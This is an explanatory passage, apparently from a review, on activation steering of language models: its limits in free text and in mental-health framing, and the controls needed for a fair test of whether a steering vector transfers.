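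Later methods have reduced the problem without removing it. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of its prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. It calls these prompts "anti-steerable", meaning that their scores hardly moved, not that they moved backwards. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the scores, but often made the text incoherent or took it off topic. For six of the seven behaviours in one comparison, the most accurate vector came from a different behaviour's data. A vector's success at changing a bias is therefore weak evidence that it represents that bias.

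### Steering a whole text

Steering has to change only one letter in multiple choice, but in free text it has to affect hundreds of words, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. The mechanism may differ too. Gupta and colleagues found eight attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) behind most of the effect of wrong hints in multiple choice. Resetting them reversed 69 to 92 percent of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The same circuit of heads played only a modest role in sycophancy in free-form answers.

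*Beyond Multiple Choice*, by Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), reports the broadest test of free text. They steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers in 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They targeted properties of the text, not cognitive biases. The table shows average scores for news summaries by the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters. The last column shows the effect of asking for the property in the prompt instead of steering.

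| Property | λ = −2 | λ = −1 | No steering | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Focus on a topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Complexity (the vector points towards simpler text) | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 | 5.00 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Steering clearly works on sentiment, although the second step upwards is twice as large as the first. Complexity falls until λ = 1, then rises slightly. Toxicity hardly appears until λ = 2, probably because of safety training, and at that point the quality of the text also breaks down.

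At high steering strengths, the models' summaries included invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that weren't in the article. At even higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the target. An automatic scorer may count both failures as success. A confirmation-bias vector could fail similarly, by making the model invent evidence for its hypothesis rather than only favour the evidence it had.

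Larger models followed the steering better and kept their quality at strengths that ruined the smaller models' text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* cites work that found larger models aren't necessarily easier to steer, so this advantage may depend on the behaviour. Steering was stronger than prompting in small models, but prompting improved more with size, and the two were about equal in large models. Prompts also did almost no damage to quality.

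Combining the two methods gave the best balance at moderate strengths. In Gemma 3 12B, λ = 0.5 with a matching prompt changed sentiment about as much as λ = 1.5 without one. Braun and colleagues also tried skipping steering when the activations already pointed far enough towards the target, which did less damage but weakened control.

### Framing in conversations about mental health

Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, steered a behaviour that is closer to judgement. They use "framing" to mean the context of a request, not gains and losses. They wrote 653 groups of prompts about mild distress, each with a plain version and five others. In one group, the plain version describes someone who feels emotionally unsettled and doesn't know what to make of it, while the documentation version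 begins "Patient reports general emotional uncertainty". Annotators judged whether each reply offered restrained support or read more into the person's state than the person had said.

Across seven models with at most 9 billion parameters, the documentation version multiplied the odds of an interpretive reply by about six (a logistic regression coefficient of 1.81). Mentioning a mental health support setting made no significant difference. Gemma-9B gave an interpretive reply 35 percent of the time for the plain version and 96 percent of the time for the documentation version. Some of this increase may be sensible, because a note about a patient seems to come from a professional who wants an interpretation. These versions therefore differ in what the writer seems to want, whereas versions of the disease problem should differ only in wording.

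To steer the models, Bedoui and colleagues subtracted the difference between activations for interpretive and restrained replies, at strengths up to 2, with 50 prompts per model. Moderate strengths reduced interpretive replies in several models, especially Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, without making many more replies evasive or disengaged. Other models hardly responded. At higher strengths, interpretive replies partly came back in several models, so a larger coefficient can give a smaller reduction.

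Bedoui and colleagues don't describe a test with random vectors, so the reduction in interpretive replies could come from a general disturbance to the model. A lower rate of these replies also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is less sensitive to framing, because the gap between the plain and documentation versions could be as wide as before.

### What a fair test of transfer needs

A test has to change the format of the answer. Otherwise, a vector that only promotes one letter or phrase can appear to change the bias. Swapping the labels helps, but *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it can also hide an effect. Suppose strong steering makes a model choose A 90 percent of the time, up from 50. If A is the biased answer in half the trials and the unbiased one in the other half, the biased share is 90 percent in one half and 10 percent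 in the other. The average is still 50 percent, so the researcher concludes that steering does nothing. Reporting the halves separately would show the shift toward A. Weaker steering might also have shown a real effect on the bias that the shift toward A hid.

After changing the labels, the researcher should change the type of response. If a framing vector was calibrated on a five-point preference scale, the researcher should try it on a choice between a sure option and a gamble, and then on written advice. People who don't know the setting should judge what the advice recommends. The researcher should also read the text as well as score it. In one condition of *How Language Models Choose Sides*, 98.3 percent of the responses were stuck in repetition, yet the automatic score was 0.276, well above the 0.156 for the direction that best separated the cases.

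The test experiment must also be left out of the material used to build the vector and choose its strength. Gupta and colleagues left out one type of hint when selecting attention heads, then reset those heads on the omitted type, which reversed 60 to 98 percent of the changed answers in the two models they tried. A similar test for confirmation bias could build the vector from article choices and test it on which cards a model turns over, with negated rules to separate confirmation from matching. The researcher should fix λ in advance and report how far the new score is from the target, because scores can stay in the right order across settings even when all of them miss their targets.

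Unrelated tasks show whether the change weakened the model's other abilities, provided that they are run at the steering strength that produced the change. They should include cases where the steered behaviour is useful. Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma-2-2b's attention to a user's suggested answer to a tenth of its normal level. This removed 75 percent of the extra errors caused by wrong suggestions, but also 76 percent of the extra accuracy from right ones, so the model was no better at distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones.

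Finally, random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers, show how much effect any disturbance would have. Huang and colleagues' learned vectors do no better than random vectors, or than vectors at a right angle to the learned ones. Beating random vectors isn't enough, because a vector for the letter A would also do that. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* therefore also removes the part of the vector that acts on the answer letters and tests what is left. It adds games in which steering should have no effect, and runs the whole procedure at a strength of zero to check that the setup itself changes nothing. For a framing vector, a comparable check would be to steer with a direction for caution. If that shrinks the gap between the two wordings just as much, the researcher has probably not found anything specific to framing.
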